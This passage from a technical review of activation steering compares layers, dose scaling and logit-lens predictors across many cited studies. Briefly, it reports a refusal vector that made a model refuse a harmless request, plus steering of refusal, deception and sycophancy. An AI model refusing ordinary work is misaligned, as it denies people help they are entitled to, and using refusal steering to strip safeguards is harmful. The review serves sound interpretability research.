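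Plateaus might also explain why Billa's London-to-Paris vector failed at layer 13, since an earlier injection leaves more layers to flatten its effect. Raising the strength there could test this. If the vector is inside a plateau, it should suddenly start to work, unless the text loses coherence first. More strength should not help if the vector's direction is wrong.

Finlayson and colleagues used the edges of these regions, which they call basins, to choose the steering strength. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, they found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. Moving the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also steered models from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength each time so the activation landed in the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese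 tokens and 4% more Chinese ones.

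## At which layers has steering worked?

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, did much to establish the habit of steering at the middle layers. They averaged activation differences over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice answers and used the averages to steer seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), Rimsky and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect.

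Later researchers often relied on that result instead of repeating the search. Hundia and colleagues started their layer sweep at layer 10 because the first and last layers had been hard to steer in earlier work, including the Llama 2 experiments. Starting there saves many runs but leaves earlier layers, such as layer 6, untested.

### Difference-of-means vectors

Sometimes layer 6 does work. Bajwa and Poesio made difference-of-means vectors for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added each layer's vector while the model read a transcript that didn't show the behaviour, then asked the model whether it did. They picked the five neighbouring layers that moved the answer furthest towards yes. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for the single best layer for refusal in three other models:

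| Behaviour | Model | Best layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 to 15 of 32 | 34% to 47% |
| Awareness of high stakes | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 to 10 of 32 | 19% to 31% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 to 10 of 32 | 19% to 31% |
| Refusal | Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 26 | 58% |
| Refusal | Llama 3.2 3B | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Refusal | Qwen 3 8B | 20 of 36 | 56% |

Hundia and colleagues also steered sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, but their sweep did not include four of the five layers that Bajwa and Poesio chose for sycophancy.

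The two studies measured different things, though. When Bajwa and Poesio let the steered model write its own replies and had another model grade them, the grades for the behaviour hardly changed in most tests, even where the yes-or-no answers had changed a lot. Layers 6 to 10 may therefore be the best place to change how the model judges a transcript, but not to change what it writes. The free-text test also steered more strongly, at all five layers at once and by the full distance between the two groups' averages at each layer. If the five vectors point in similar directions, the stream leaves the block with up to five times the intended change. That may be why the coherence of the sycophancy replies fell from 9.67 out of 10 at half strength to 2.88 at full strength.

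Small differences between layers can also be due to chance. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that a calmness vector would improve a model's performance on hacking challenges most when applied near layer 21. The mean gains at layers 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 were 0.6, 2.3, 0.5, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals included zero. After the first three repetitions, the gain at layer 15 had been 3.4 points. Picking the best of many layers tends to favor one whose score was raised by chance. Hundia and colleagues chose layers using 50 validation questions, where an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points. They then measured accuracy on separate test questions, which keeps this selection from inflating the final score, but chance can still affect which layer is chosen.

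### Differences between models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested two kinds of vector that stand in for worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and steering adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with examples, and steering replaces the activation on the new prompt with it. The tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

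Da Silva and colleagues tried steering at every layer and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when it saw five worked examples. Task vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with the default settings, and in 52% after a search over steering strength and the number of attention heads. Even after that search, 24% of combinations didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy at any layer.

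The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so their performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. None of the architectural differences that Da Silva and colleagues checked, such as the number of layers or heads, explained the pattern. A layer that works in one model family is therefore only a rough guide to which layer will work in another.

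### Vectors trained at each layer

A difference of means can fail at a layer for two reasons: the layer may be a bad place to steer, or the averages may give a poor vector there. Training a separate vector at each layer helps to tell these apart, because training can find whatever direction and length work best. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* did this with reinforcement learning. Each training run adjusted one vector at one layer to make the model solve more maths problems. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on six maths benchmarks:

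| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Best layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In the Qwen model, every layer from 0 to 22 gave between 70% and 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In the Llama model, every layer but the last gave between 57% and 88%. So early layers are not inherently hard to steer. However, part of the gain can be achieved without steering. These scores come from text that the model sampled at random according to its probabilities. If the Qwen model always picks its most likely token, it scores 24.8 without steering, so making it less random adds 10.5 points on its own.

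Layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model were an exception, scoring only 21 while layer 25 scored 38.2. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, since a vector trained just after that step worked much better. This is puzzling because the direct path bypasses the normalisation, so a vector that works after layer 25 would reach the same point unchanged if added one layer earlier. Either layer 25's response to the vector spoils the effect, or training failed to find a vector that works.

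Steering at the last layer was clearly weaker in both models. In the Qwen model, the last layer's vector mostly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

Adding the vector one layer earlier, before the final block instead of after it, helped a lot. The second-to-last layer's vector did only about as well as the last layer's own vector when both were added after the final block, so the extra gain must come from that block's response. Adding the vector between the block's attention and its multilayer perceptron kept more than half of the gain in the Qwen model and about 70% in the Llama model, so most of the response seems to come from the perceptron.

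Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a more general decline in how well steering worked near the output. They trained fixed vectors to imitate a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors worked well at lower and middle layers but poorly at high ones, where longer training barely helped. Gradients at the high layers were about as large as at lower ones, so a weak training signal wasn't the cause. Fine-tuning only the weights of a high layer still worked.

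What the late vectors lacked was a way to vary with the context. Cai and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with

$$\delta(h) = b\,\sigma(a^\top h)$$

which still adds a single direction $b$, but with a strength that depends on the current activation $h$ through a learned vector $a$ and a nonlinearity $\sigma$. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested. A version with as many parameters but a constant strength did not.

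A fixed vector added at a lower layer has a different effect at each token, because the blocks above it have a different Jacobian for each token. A fixed vector added near the output pushes the logits in nearly the same direction at every token. This is fine when the goal is always the same word, as with Billa's Paris vector and other factual concepts that steer only at late layers. It is much less useful for reasoning, where the right word changes at every step.

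The two studies of trained vectors differ on how close to the output steering still works. Steering at layers 25 and 26 of the 28-layer Qwen model still gave more than three quarters of the full gain. The training goals may explain the difference. A vector trained with rewards for correct answers can succeed by changing a few important tokens, but one trained to imitate another model has to produce the right probabilities at every token.

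### Does an early vector turn into a late one?

Since vectors at many layers bring similar gains, an early vector might simply turn into the later layer's vector on its way up. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this with the comparison described earlier, between an early vector's shift at each later layer and the vector trained there. It also compared each token's shift with the mean shift at that layer, which measures how consistent the direction is. For the Qwen model's first-layer vector, the average cosine similarities were:

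| Measured at layer | 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 27 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the mean shift | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Similarity to that layer's own vector | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The shift keeps a common direction all the way up through the layers, though a weaker one than "consistent" might suggest. The lowest cosine with the mean shift, 0.31, is far above the roughly 0.017 expected by chance. But if each token's shift has a cosine of $c$ with the mean, and the rest of each shift is unrelated across tokens, then two tokens' shifts have a cosine of only $c^2$ with each other, which is about 0.1 when $c$ is 0.31.

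The second row rules out the early vector becoming the later one, but the two could still do the same job, since vectors at right angles can have the same effect on behaviour. To check, the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the originals, and neither worked as well. Cai and colleagues got a different result on science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each at right angles to all earlier sets at every layer they steered. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two vectors work differently.

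The shifts also become more alike by the top of the model. In the Qwen model, the mean shifts there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 for any two injection layers other than the last, so the vectors seem to produce similar final shifts even though their effects differ in earlier layers.

### Image tokens

Models that accept images turn each image into tokens, which pass through the same blocks as the text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered these tokens in LLaVA-Next 7B. They made 50 difference-of-means vectors from random pairs of image categories and added them at every image token. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, made the model describe an outdoor picnic. The vectors worked best at early layers and had less effect at deeper ones.

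Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the later layers no longer use the image tokens, so they set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this at an early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. By then, attention had apparently moved the necessary information to the text tokens. A vector added to an image token after this transfer can no longer affect the answer. Simple classifiers could still identify the image category from image tokens at late layers, so those tokens still contained the information even though the model no longer used it.

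This evidence has two weaknesses. Coherence is a lenient test, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would pass. The sweep also used vectors of the same size at every layer, although the stream grows in later layers, so the vectors' shrinking relative size could account for some of the decline. Setting tokens to zero avoids the second problem because it removes everything at any layer.

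### Cancelling the shift partway

Another way to trace a vector's effect is to cancel it at a later layer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, did this in Gemma-3-4B with 32 prompts that suggest a wrong answer. Their vectors came from training the model to respond the same way with and without misleading additions to the prompt. The test has three steps:

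1. Run the model normally and record the margin by which it prefers the correct answer to the suggested one.
2. Add the vector and record both the new margin and the shift in the residual stream at each later layer.
3. Add the vector again, but subtract the recorded shift at one later layer.

If steering raises the margin by 4 and only 0.2 remains after the subtraction, 95% of the effect passed through the subtracted shift. Gautam and colleagues found values close to 100% at every middle layer they tried.

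This test mainly confirms that the recorded shift was complete. The residual stream is the only route from one block to the next, so subtracting the entire shift at every affected token must return the model to its unsteered state. Subtracting only the part along the original vector would be more useful, because it would show how much of the effect depends on that direction and how much on the blocks' responses.

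Cheng and colleagues tested their refusal vectors more selectively by letting the steered values through some of the connections between the model's parts and resetting all the others to their unsteered values. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of the 8,790 connections above the injection layer recovered 85% of the effect on the next-token choice, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered values made steering only 8.83% less effective across three models. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing the content that attention passes along, and its effect on which tokens attend to each other matters little.

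### A fixed strength is not a fixed dose

The growth of the stream can distort a layer sweep. Suppose that two layers respond in exactly the same way. In both, steering works best when the added vector is 10% as long as the activation, and the text falls apart at 40%. The activation is 50 units long at the lower layer and 200 at the higher one:

| Length of the added vector | Dose at the lower layer | Dose at the higher layer | Apparent best layer |
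|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | Lower |
| 20 | 40% | 10% | Higher |

A sweep at either strength would make one layer look clearly best, even though the layers are equally good. Trying several strengths at each layer helps if the range is wide enough. Hundia and colleagues used multipliers from 1 to 10, so their sweep is less prone to this problem than a single-strength sweep.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the dose to each token's own activation:

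$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. Bajwa and Poesio instead measured the dose against the natural difference between the two groups of prompts. The two units may disagree, because the difference between the groups can grow faster or slower than the stream.

Steering can appear not to work at all in one model if the dose was chosen for another. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that the typical difference between categories of medical concepts has a length of 18.1 in one Qwen model and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B. A dose that steered the Qwen model changed 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma, compared with 12 for a random vector. At the same relative dose, steering changed 118 answers in Gemma.

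Differences in raw vector length cause a similar error. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), refusal vectors for one Llama-based model ranged in length from 2.8 to 5.9, but the absolute step needed to change the model's response varied little between them. With raw vectors, the longest would need less than half the multiplier of the shortest, so it would look twice as efficient.

Scaling steering strength to activation length doesn't make all layers comparable, because the same relative strength can be too much at one late layer and too little at another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled strength this way in a model with 2 billion parameters, where the activation's length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same setting therefore added a vector 2.5 times as long at layer 24, though its length relative to the activation was the same. Steering at layer 24 still made the text incoherent.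 At a late layer of a larger model, however, most vectors needed more strength than the experiment allowed.

### Which predictions hold?

The prediction that early injection has more variable effects holds for the direction of the shift but not for accuracy. At the top of the Qwen model, the average similarity between a token's shift and the mean shift was 0.57 for the vector added at layer 0, 0.70 for layer 10 and 0.92 for layer 26. Accuracy scores for the first fourteen layers were all between 35.1 and 38.4, while those for the last six ranged from 20.9 to 38.2. Training had adapted each of these vectors to the blocks above it. Difference-of-means vectors are not adapted in this way, so they could still be less reliable when added early. The layer sweeps of such vectors mostly compare averages, so they don't show whether this is so.

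The prediction that late injection works mainly through the direct path holds well at the last layer, where the word "To" could largely replace the Qwen vector. One layer lower, the final block's response also contributed, adding 7.5 points in Qwen and 5.4 in Llama. The direct path explains most of the result only when injection is at the last layer or two.

A fixed strength is a different dose at each layer, but the relative dose predicts the effect less well than the equations suggested. The equations treat the stream's length as the main thing that changes with depth. The failures at late layers suggest that the vector's direction and the number of blocks left to respond to it also matter, and calibrating the strength can't correct for either.

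## Which measurements predict where steering will work?

A layer sweep takes many steered runs. It would be cheaper to measure something in the unsteered model and choose the layer from that. Researchers have proposed three kinds of measurement:

- **Downstream sensitivity** is how strongly the output responds to a small change at a layer. Steering can't work where there is no response, but a very strong response might make the result unpredictable. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether high sensitivity is good or bad.
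- **Readout alignment** is how far a direction already points at the intended output tokens. An aligned vector should work through the direct path even if no later block responds to it.
- **Class separation** is how far apart the activations for the two sets of prompts lie. If they overlap heavily, their difference of means may be mostly noise.

These measurements can lead to different choices of layer. Alignment is usually highest near the output, while separation is often already clear in the middle of the network.

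### Scoring concepts with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining blocks. Billa uses it to define a score, $A_{\text{lin}}$, the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first at a given layer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would score practically zero. Computing the score takes one ordinary run per prompt and one extra multiplication per layer. For a 32-layer model, Billa estimates that this takes about a thirtieth of the computation of a full layer sweep.

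Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile consists of the score, the probe gap, and a sensitivity measure, $\lambda$. To measure the probe gap, Billa trained a small network to correct each activation before the lens is applied, then subtracted the plain lens score from the corrected score. A large gap means that the layer contains the answer in a form that the output layer can't decode directly.

Billa first compared concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, and the lens score was a poor predictor of which ones would steer well. The rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means two rankings agree exactly. Billa then built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and could test 23 or 24 of them in each of five models. For each family, Billa compared the highest lens score at any layer with the largest rise in the target token's probability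 from steering at any layer. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91.

Part of this is a floor effect. The "ancient or modern" family, for example, had a lens score of zero in Gemma-2-2B and did not steer at all, and each such family makes the correlation look better. Leaving out families that score below 0.1 gives a harder test:

| Model | All families | Families scoring above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
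| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 families) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 families) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 families) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 families) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 families) |

In the three Qwen and Llama models, the score clearly does more than separate concepts that can't be steered from the rest. For the other two models, there are too few families to tell a correlation of about 0.5 from chance.

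A high score may also just mean that the model can answer the prompt correctly. When Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, the lens usually recovered the answer too, but on prompts the model got wrong, the score was between 0 and 0.17. Scores from Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.88, nearly as high as the 0.91 for Llama's own scores. The score therefore seems to capture how easy a concept is for language models in general. This means researchers can screen concepts on a small model before steering a large one, but it weakens the case that a model's steering vectors work because of alignment inside that particular model.

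Applying the lens to the steering vector tests alignment more directly. In three models, steering tended to have a larger effect when the vector pointed more strongly at the target token, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84. This measurement also explains a failure that the score did not predict. Gemma had a respectable score of 0.27 for telling even from odd numbers, but steering raised the probability of the target token by only 0.006. When Billa read the vector through the output layer, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd".

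### Does the lens pick the right layer?

To compare layers, Billa used five larger families and steered each towards one fixed token, such as "Spanish" for questions about countries. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens score was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect also appeared late, and its rank correlation with the score across layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 by family.

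Any two quantities that rise late in the network will correlate this way. Billa therefore removed the linear effect of layer number, which left a correlation of 0.51 for the five families together. This control is weaker than it looks. Both curves are flat at first and then jump, and subtracting a straight line doesn't remove a jump. It is more informative to compare the lens with a rule that requires no measurement at all, such as always steering at layer 24, the next-to-last layer. The table shows how much each choice raised the probability of the target token:

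| Family | Best layer | Lens choice | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word forms | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

The lens was never worse than the fixed rule, but it was clearly better only for geography. For this model, following the lens mostly means steering near the top of the network. Some of the vectors were also rough estimates, since Billa had only four target prompts for word forms and three for analogies.

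The lens results in the table leave out layer 25, the last one. If it were included, the lens would select it for geography, even though steering there has only 0.1% of its best effect. After the last block, the lens does the same calculation as the model's output layer, so its score should equal the model's accuracy. For geography, however, the score was 28% and the model's accuracy was 60%. Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently, but the output layer receives that same representation. A simpler explanation is that the activation recorded as layer 25 isn't the one the output layer receives.

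The London-to-Paris experiment gave the same pattern in a second model. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, the vector worked at layer 13, where the lens score was highest, and had no effect at layer 8, where the score was zero. This is good evidence against always steering factual concepts at the middle layer. It is weaker evidence that the lens score predicts where steering will work, since always steering near the top would also have avoided layer 8.

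### Three regimes

Billa combines the lens score with the score of the trained network to divide layers into three regimes:

1. If both scores are low, the concept isn't yet in the residual stream, and no steering method can work.
2. If only the trained network scores well, the concept is present but the output layer can't read it. A difference of means fails, though more complex methods may succeed.
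3. If the lens score is high, a difference of means works.

The middle regime can cover much of the network. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the trained network gave the right answer for more than half of the prompts at layer 1, but the lens didn't reach 10% until layer 19.

The claim about the lowest regime is too strong. Steering can add information that a layer doesn't yet contain, and later blocks can use it. For example, the reasoning vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* improved accuracy considerably even when added at the first layer. The claim that a difference of means fails in the middle regime fits Billa's factual concepts, but it fits other tasks less well.

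### What does $\lambda$ measure?

Billa measures sensitivity by adding ten small random vectors to the activation, one at a time, and averaging how far the logits move:

$$\lambda(\ell) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\|f(h_\ell + r\,\epsilon_k) - f(h_\ell)\|}{r}, \qquad r = 0.01\,\|h_\ell\|$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the model up to the logits, and each $\epsilon_k$ is a random unit vector. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, $\lambda$ correlated with the steering effect at −0.71 for the five families together and at −0.99 for arithmetic alone. Billa concludes that a high $\lambda$ indicates an unstable layer where steering has unpredictable effects.

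Because $\lambda$ is an absolute gain, it is smaller where the stream is longer, even if the model is equally sensitive to a 1% change at both layers. Each test change is 1% of the stream's length, and the formula divides by the size of that change. Suppose such a change moves the logits by 5 units at both a lower layer, where the stream has length 50, and a higher layer, where it has length 200. The changes have lengths of 0.5 and 2, so $\lambda$ is 10 at the lower layer and 2.5 at the higher one.

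Billa's figures for arithmetic show a steady decline until the last layer:

| Layer | 18 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 1,038 | 880 | 699 | 583 | 415 | 1,469 |
| Lens score | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 0.643 | 0.573 |

Between layers 18 and 24, $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 2.5. If the stream's length grew by 15% per layer, that alone would lower $\lambda$ by a factor of 2.3. Billa doesn't report the length, so the 15% is only an illustration, but ordinary growth could account for nearly all of the decline.

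The paper controls for depth when it tests the lens score, but not when it tests $\lambda$. How much of the −0.71 correlation would remain after controlling for depth depends on how closely $\lambda$ and the steering effect each follow depth. If their correlations with depth were −0.9 and 0.75, the −0.71 would shrink to about −0.1. If they were −0.7 and 0.7, it would shrink to about −0.4. Without the control, one can't tell whether $\lambda$ predicts anything that the layer number doesn't.

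Layer 25 is the best evidence that $\lambda$ might predict steering failures that depth would miss. Based on depth alone, it should be the most promising layer, but $\lambda$ jumps to its highest value in the table there, and steering arithmetic failed. However, this is a single layer, and the one where the recorded activation may be wrong.

Billa also looked at $\lambda$ within a single layer, which holds depth constant. Among prompts on which steering failed, 10% to 27% fell into a group with high $\lambda$. But the grouping included only failures, so it doesn't show whether high $\lambda$ is less common among successes.

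Even a $\lambda$ adjusted for the stream's length would rely on random directions and very small changes. Random vectors are a poor guide to the gain of a particular steering vector, and a 1% change is probably well inside any activation plateau. A fairer test of sensitivity as a predictor would measure the relative gain of the actual steering vector at close to its intended strength.

### Steering that the lens doesn't predict

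Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail wherever the lens couldn't find the answer, but it often worked there. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming capitals, forming plurals and giving antonyms, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each steering vector is the difference between the mean activations on prompts with worked examples and on the same prompts without them. Nadaf calls these function vectors, although Da Silva and colleagues use that term for vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads.

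Each task had eight different wordings. Nadaf tested every vector on the wording it came from and on the other seven, for a total of 4,032 pairs of different wordings. Most vectors worked almost as well on a new wording. After accounting for the task, the alignment between two wordings' vectors was almost no help in predicting this transfer.

Nadaf then compared steering with the lens for each of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as a success if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens if the correct token was among its top ten for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. By the paper's definition, steering accuracy should be the average over the eight wordings, but the published counts match the best wording instead. The averages in the paper's own tables give the counts in the right-hand column:

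| | Best wording | Average over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Only steering succeeds | 10 | 9 |
| Only the lens succeeds | 3 | 8 |
| Neither succeeds | 1 | 2 |

Cases where only steering succeeds are real on either count. Nadaf's claim that the reverse is rare depends on which count one uses.

The most striking case is naming capitals in the Llama base model. With the best wording, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens ranked it in the top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. Part of this gap comes from how Nadaf measured it. Nadaf applied the lens to unsteered prompts without examples, on which the model named the capital only 8% of the time, so there was little for the lens to detect. Steering was also scored more leniently, because the answer could appear anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens had to detect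 the answer's first token immediately.

Nadaf also tried stronger ways of reading the activations. Rescaling each coordinate before applying the lens made almost no difference. A small trained network found the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had succeeded. The test can't show much for three of the remaining five, which involve naming an object's colour. That task has only about eight colours, so a top-ten list can include nearly all of them regardless of the object. A control network trained on shuffled answers scored at least as well as the real one.

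Decoding the vectors gives better evidence against the lens. Nadaf read them through the output layer, as Billa did, and even vectors with more than 90% steering accuracy decoded mostly to unrelated word fragments. On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to any prompt in the task.

### How indirect paths can reconcile the results

Billa and Nadaf used their vectors for different tasks. Billa's geography vector pushes every prompt towards the same word, "Spanish", whereas Nadaf's capitals vector has to produce Paris for France and Rome for Italy. Because the right word varies between prompts, as it does in reasoning, the direct path isn't enough, and later blocks have to combine the vector with the country in the prompt.

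A small example shows how this can work. Suppose the stream has three coordinates. The coordinate $p$ signals that the answer should be in the past tense, and $c$ is 1 if the verb is "walk" and −1 if it is "eat". The output layer reads only $y$, which is the logit of "walked" minus the logit of "ate". A later block adds $p \times c$ to $y$. Steering raises $p$ from 0 to 1:

| Verb | $y$ read from the vector | Change in $y$ after the block |
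|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 | 1 |
| eat | 0 | −1 |

The vector steers both prompts correctly, although the lens reads zero for it. A lens that included the block's average response, as the Jacobian lens does, would also read zero, because the two changes cancel in that average.

Billa's explanation for why the lens works leaves out these indirect paths. Billa approximates the output for a steered activation as the lens reading of the activation plus the lens reading of the vector. That is reasonable when only a few blocks remain, but much less so at earlier layers, where many remain.

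The best layers for steering fit this account. Averaged over all tasks, they are about layer 11 for Llama, 13 for Mistral and 21 for Gemma, or 36% to 50% of the way up, although Nadaf's abstract gives layers 2 to 8. When the answer became readable through the lens, it typically did so about 12 layers higher. Function vectors therefore work best when many blocks remain, unlike Billa's single-token vectors, which work best near the end of the network.

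In Mistral, steering raised the share of prompts for which the lens could read an object's colour from 1% to 92%, so the blocks above the injection had evidently converted the vector into an answer. In Llama and Gemma, the lens readings barely changed for the tasks where only steering had succeeded. Nadaf suggests that the vectors in these two models act by redirecting attention or by changing which parts of the multilayer perceptrons respond. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering hardly depends on attention weights, which makes the perceptrons the more likely candidate, though function vectors could behave differently.

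Llama's lens readings for capitals after steering are puzzlingly low, never exceeding 7.8% at any layer. If the steered model's first token were usually the right capital, the reading at the last layer would be high, because the lens and the output layer are identical there. Either the answer usually came a token or two later, or the measurement missed the last layer. In either case, the low readings don't prove that the vector works through a channel the lens can't detect.

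Readout alignment is therefore a sensible predictor when the goal is one particular word and the injection is near the output. It isn't a good reason to rule out a vector whose correct output depends on the prompt. For such tasks, the model's accuracy without steering or examples may be a better first check. Across Nadaf's 12 tasks, this accuracy correlated with steering accuracy at 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the model.

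### Separation between the two groups

Class separation doesn't depend on the output layer, so it can be used for behaviours such as refusal that have no single target token. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, turn it into a rule for choosing layers. They compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. They then project each group's mean activation onto this direction and steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs:

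$$(\mu_+ \cdot \hat d)\,(\mu_- \cdot \hat d) < 0$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the groups overlap in the early layers, separate clearly in the middle and move somewhat closer again near the top. When Dang and Ngo tested the rule in three models, steering the selected layers worked better than steering a random half, the lower half, the upper half or all layers. However, they had tuned the steering to suit their selection.

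The rule depends on where zero lies, not only on how far apart the groups are. Projections of 2 and −2 pass, while projections of 5 and 1 fail, even though the groups are 4 units apart in both cases. The position of zero matters because Dang and Ngo rotate activations around zero instead of adding a vector. Ordinary steering shifts both groups by the same amount wherever zero lies, so their result doesn't show that the sign rule would work for ordinary steering.

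Billa's refusal experiment is closer to ordinary steering and used separation instead of the lens. In a 16-layer Llama model, the separability of the two groups of prompts correlated with the steering effect across eight layers (r = 0.945). Steering worked from layer 8 upwards, which includes the middle of the network. Steering had almost no effect at four of the eight layers, all very early, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between early and later layers.

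Separation alone does not reliably predict where steering will work, however. Billa's classifiers could tell the groups apart even at layers where steering failed. Steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004 for sequences, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. With 2,304 coordinates, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups, but that direction may differ from the steering vector, and later blocks may not use it. Measuring separation along the difference of means avoids the mismatch with the steering vector, but later blocks may still not use that direction.

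### Agreement between examples

Even at a fixed layer, steering works much more reliably for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

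They found that directional agreement helps to predict which behaviours are reliable. Each training example gives one difference between two activations, and directional agreement is the cosine similarity between these differences and their average, the steering vector. For example:

| Differences from two examples | Average | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.98 |
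| $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.32 |

Both pairs produce the same steering vector, but the vector describes the first pair well and the second badly. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the individual examples, because the vector's length and direction are the same in both.

Braun and colleagues also measured separation with the discriminability index, which compares the distance between the two groups with their spread along the steering direction:

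$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the groups' average positions along that direction, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours with high agreement and a high $d'$. Braun interprets this as a limit of the method, since a single constant vector is too simple to represent some behaviours.

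All these measurements come from one layer of one model, so they help predict which behaviours can be steered, but not at which layers. They also don't require each behaviour to have a single correct direction. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. All seven kinds worked about equally well, but the cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

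LayerNavigator, a method from Sun and colleagues (2025), scores each layer by adding a measure of class separation to a measure of directional agreement, then selects the layer with the highest total. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) found that the selected layer could shift by up to 17 positions when they perturbed the input text, for example with synonyms or altered characters.

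## Can steering vectors be calculated from the downstream Jacobian?

Calculating a steering vector as a difference of means over chosen prompts does not ensure that later layers respond to it. The Jacobian describes that response, so one can also use it to solve for a vector that affects those layers. The resulting vector depends on the intended effect.

### The direction that changes a later layer most

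MELBO (2024) is a search for the largest effect of any kind, and it needs no contrasting prompts. An optimiser adjusts a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer until it moves the activations at a chosen later layer as far as possible. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=R}\ \big\|F(h_\ell+\theta)-F(h_\ell)\big\|$$

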